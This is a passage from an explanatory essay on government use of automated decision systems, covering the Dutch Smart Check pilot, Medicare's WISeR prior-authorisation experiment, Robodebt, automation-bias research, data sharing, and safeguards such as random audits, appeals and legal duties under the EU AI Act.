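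In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did without finding more problems. The city abandoned it that November, after spending about €500,000.

The reversal shows that a model corrected to have equal error rates on past investigations may not have them among new applicants, who may differ from the people staff chose to investigate before. Critics took the failure as evidence that cities shouldn't score welfare applicants at all. But the pilot served its purpose by exposing the fault when the model had affected only 1,600 applications. Abandoning the model left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and they may be biased too.

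### Medicare's contractors earn from refusals

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, is running a much larger experiment. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed advance approval for certain services to be sure of payment. Private companies use AI to assess the requests. The government chose the services because it considers them prone to fraud or misuse, and says it wants to save money and protect patients from unneeded care, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

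Companies in the WISeR pilot earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. The American Hospital Association puts that share at 10% to 20%, according to HFMA. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists safeguards: a clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and a company earns nothing from a refusal that is overturned. A poor score for accuracy and speed reduces the payment rate by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

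Suppose a company receives 50 requests that it should refuse and 50 that it should approve, and earns $150 per refusal. A careful company refuses only the 50 it should and earns $7,500. A careless one refuses all 100, has its rate cut by 10%, and earns $13,500.

| Wrong refusals overturned, out of 50 | Careless company's income |
|---|---|
| 5 | $12,825 |
| 25 | $10,125 |
| 45 | $7,425 |

A company makes money from wrong refusals unless doctors and patients get about nine in ten of them overturned. In practice, the incentive to refuse wrongly is weaker, because the company must pay to process resubmissions and CMS can withhold payment or end its contract.

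Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. By comparison, private Medicare insurers refused 12% of requests in 2025, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands*. CMS picked the services the companies review because it thought doctors overused them, so a higher refusal rate is to be expected, and the figures don't show how many refusals were wrong.

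The delays are better documented. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. The warning letters show that CMS was checking its contractors, but they don't establish that patients lost care they needed. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), EFF published about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints, including a notice from Innovaccer, in Ohio, that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

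In May, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to end it.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that an agency could use the same technology to approve necessary treatment as fast as possible. Using AI does not require Medicare to pay for refusals. Medicare pays its regular contractors the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

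### Why errors stay hidden

Suppose an authority makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, and 1% of them wrongly harm someone. If 5% of those 10,000 people appeal and win, the authority records 500 errors, a rate of 0.05%. Managers could sincerely report that 99.95% of decisions were right, although the true error rate is 20 times the recorded rate.

Few people appeal, partly because appealing takes time, documents and confidence, which people on benefits often lack. Some never learn that software made the decision. Others pay a small debt they do not owe because disputing it would cost more.

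Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* mentions a 2018 finding by the health department's inspector general that private Medicare insurers had overturned 75% of refusals on appeal. The inspector also found that only about 1% of refusals were appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, then, about ten were appealed and seven or eight of those proved wrong. If the same share of all 1,000 were wrong, that would be about 750. The true figure is probably lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but nobody can calculate it from appeals alone.

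Even successful appeals may not change how an agency operates. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative tribunal, gave the first of five decisions that Robodebt debts were unlawful. The Royal Commission into the scheme counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected income averaging, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an interview with a minister published by the Department of Social Services. That is about one case for every thousand people affected, although every debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

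The government neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor followed them. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so an appeal would have made the issue public. The Royal Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times, said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". The manager of the department's appeals branch later said that her 400 staff couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, which is about 33 each. A language model could now sort them by legal issue in a day. It would have found hundreds of rulings against the same method, but someone would still have had to act on them.

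### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Authorities often answer these worries by pointing out that a person reviews each decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it.

Human review may catch some of an automated system's errors but can still leave many in place. Michigan's agency found that 85% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which an employee played some part. Employees may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure their effect, but a review process that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is a poor safeguard. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined the help they got, and the Panoptykon Foundation reported that clerks changed the software's choice in 0.58% of cases.

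Experiments can measure the effect more precisely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
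| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong.

Other evidence is more encouraging. A fault in a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused it to show wrong risk scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They could see the family's history themselves and were free to disagree. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants didn't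 show this pattern, possibly because the childcare scandal had just made them wary.

A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone helps reconcile these results. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary therefore has little to add, and is most useful with information the software lacks, such as what the accused person said in a phone call.

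### Pooled data and selective enforcement

A system that works exactly as instructed can also do harm if the people in charge give it the wrong instructions. Data that authorities collect to check one kind of conduct is useful for many other purposes. Tax records contain addresses and income, welfare records describe families and health, and combining them gives the government a detailed picture of most residents.

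In March 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to remove barriers to sharing data, with the stated aim of stopping waste, fraud and abuse. The aim is at least partly real, since checks on payments to dead people depend on such sharing. But in April the IRS agreed to give immigration officers addresses from tax records. The government said it needed them for criminal investigations of people who had stayed after a removal order. Officers requested addresses for 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November 2025, ruling that it probably broke the law on taxpayer confidentiality, and in February 2026 the IRS admitted that it had wrongly disclosed some of the data.

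Sharing tax data for immigration enforcement may also weaken tax enforcement. Many immigrants without legal status have filed returns because the IRS long promised to keep the returns confidential. If some of them now stop filing, the IRS loses their tax payments and its record of their income.

Selective enforcement is harder to spot. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders argue that new leaders struggle to impose their will on a large civil service but can easily change an AI model's instructions. American law forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, but an instruction to give more weight to a feature that political opponents share could target them without naming anyone.

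Suppose a tax authority oversees 50,000 charities and audits 1% of them. Someone raises the risk scores of the 2,000 that help migrants, so the authority audits 100 of those instead of 20. If 10% of charities have made a real mistake, about ten of the 100 audits will find one, and officials can point to them as proof that the scrutiny was justified. An inspector can test that claim by comparing how often audits find mistakes in each group. If audits of other charities find mistakes 30% of the time, the authority is apparently demanding less evidence before it audits charities that help migrants. The test isn't conclusive, because mistakes may be harder to find in some kinds of charity.

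In a September 2025 memorandum on political violence, the president told the head of the IRS to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances such violence. The administration said it wanted to dismantle networks behind organised attacks, while critics feared it would use the power against lawful opponents. Both sides should want a log of every change to any model used to select organisations for audit, including who ordered the change and why. The log would give an inspector or a court evidence of whether the administration had abused the power.

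The same abuse can happen when people select cases without AI. In 2013 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that IRS staff had used names such as "Tea Party" to choose which applications for tax-exempt status to review more closely. Congress and the public learned of this because the list was in writing and employees could testify, but an automated system preserves such a list only if someone requires it to.

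### What each safeguard catches and costs

A notice that gives reasons lets the person affected catch errors they can recognise, and it's easy to produce once the software records how it reached its result. If a Robodebt letter had included the words "we divided your yearly pay by 26", the student could have seen the mistake at once. Notice does little for someone who has moved house or can't judge the reasons. If the letter is missing, as in Arizona, the person also can't appeal.

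Appeals correct individual cases. If each appeal costs the authority £200 and half succeed, correcting 500 of the 10,000 errors in the earlier example costs £200,000. Correcting 2,000 would cost £800,000, which is only 80p for each decision the authority makes. An authority should stop collecting a debt while an appeal is open. A ruling that a method is unlawful should require the authority to appeal or stop using the method, so that it can't ignore hundreds of such rulings.

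Separating detection from sanction means a flag can start an inquiry but can't create a debt or a penalty. This is the most direct remedy for what went wrong in Australia and Michigan, but it also takes the most staff time. If checking each of Michigan's 40,195 automated findings had taken an hour, about 24 people could have done it in a year. At $80,000 each, they would have cost less than $2m, a tenth of the later settlement. The checks would help only if employees looked for evidence instead of just confirming the flag.

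Random quality audits find errors that nobody appeals. An authority that re-examines 2,000 decisions chosen at random from the million would expect to find about 20 errors, implying a true error rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. At an hour each, the reviews would take one person little more than a year. But the auditors must test decisions against the law and the facts. An audit that checked only whether Robodebt's software had averaged incomes correctly would have found almost no errors.

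The authority can suspend the system when these audits find too many errors. For example, if it tolerates an error rate of 1%, it could check 500 random decisions a month and suspend automated decisions if it finds 12 or more errors.

| True error rate | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of a halt that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | about 0.5% |
| 2% | 10 | about 30% |
| 3% | 15 | about 82% |
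| 5% | 25 | over 99% |

A system that meets the standard would stop needlessly about once in 15 years, while one with a 5% error rate would almost certainly stop within a month. Managers under pressure will want to raise the limit or restart early, so an outside body should set the limit and decide when to restart. The authority also needs a rule for what happens during a stop. It can stop collecting debts, but halting benefit claims could leave people without money, so payments should continue until staff have caught up.

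Public registers list which systems an authority uses and for what purpose. They cost little and help journalists, lawyers and researchers decide where to look. But they don't reveal faults by themselves, and authorities can leave out what matters most. The IRS, for example, kept about half of its AI uses off the public list.

Independent inspectors can see what the public can't, but they depend on the authority's honesty and the government's tolerance. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission named two officials as seriously corrupt but referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal trial (NACC, 2026). One of them had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Inspectors with direct access to the department's files and software wouldn't have had to rely on its answers. In the United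 States, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, citing changing priorities. A judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act counts systems that grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits as high-risk, along with several police tools, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence. Authorities that use these systems will have to keep logs, assess the effects on fundamental rights, explain decisions to those affected and assign competent people to oversee them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and public authorities generally have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before the December 2027 date.

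The Act treats tax authorities more lightly. A recital says that systems they use in administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement. A model like the Dutch one would still be covered, because it dealt with a benefit. A model that chooses ordinary tax audits probably wouldn't be, even if it produced a racial gap like the one in the IRS's audits. Registration is also weaker for the police, whose entries go into a non-public part of the EU database. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

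Data protection law covers some of the gap by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an authority couldn't avoid the rule by having an official approve whatever result a score produces.

Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, US federal agencies must test AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI. However, each agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and a later administration can replace the memorandum, which itself replaced one from the previous administration.

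Australia has not yet passed a general law on automated decisions. After the corruption findings in March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for one that would make transparency and oversight mandatory.

### Openness and gaming

Firms adapt to tests they know, so overseers have good reason to keep some signals secret. The Dutch government defended the secrecy of its SyRI model by saying that people who knew the model could adjust their behaviour. But secrecy also protects a bad model from criticism, so overseers should have to show that disclosure would help wrongdoers.

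Whether an agency should disclose how its system works depends on what people could do with the information. Nobody could have used knowledge of Robodebt's averaging to cheat, because employers supplied the yearly income totals. Disclosure would only have helped innocent people defend themselves. But a fraudster who learned that refund claims under €5,000 escape review would file claims for €4,900.

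Most of what the public needs to know about an authority's AI system doesn't help cheats. The authority can publish the system's purpose, legal basis, data sources, error rates and results for different groups, while showing the exact signals and thresholds only to an inspector or a court's expert. Once it has replaced a model, it can publish the old one in full. Someone facing a penalty also needs the specific facts against them. If the authority can't state those facts without revealing its model, it probably doesn't have enough evidence for a penalty.

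### Who watches the watchers

If AI checks firms and an inspector checks the AI, someone has to check the inspector, and so on without end. These extra layers cost little if each one re-examines a random 5% of the cases the layer below it examined, at the same cost per case. A million decisions would lead to 50,000 checks, then 2,500, then 125. Any number of layers would add no more than about 5.3% to the cost of the original decisions, and a parliamentary committee's staff could read the last 125 files themselves.

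An inspector who uses the same data and model as the authority being inspected tends to make the same mistakes. Overseers with different powers and interests who check one another therefore offer better protection than a hierarchy of inspectors. Courts can overrule an authority, journalists can expose a court's delays, and audited firms have a strong incentive to look for faults in the auditor's software.

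In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested that the regress can also end with people who enforce rules from conviction, because a system that lets them act needs no final guardian. A fair objection is that relying on conviction is risky, since such people can be dismissed, ignored or absent.

Robodebt gives some support to both views. The official checks failed for years. The Ombudsman was deceived, the department ignored the tribunal, and the Royal Commission's report also criticised the Information Commissioner's office, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Individuals then challenged their debts in court, and a law firm brought the class action on a no-win, no-fee basis. The judge doubted that anyone would have funded the case otherwise. Governments can make such challenges less dependent on luck by paying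 for test cases from a fund that the authority under challenge doesn't control.
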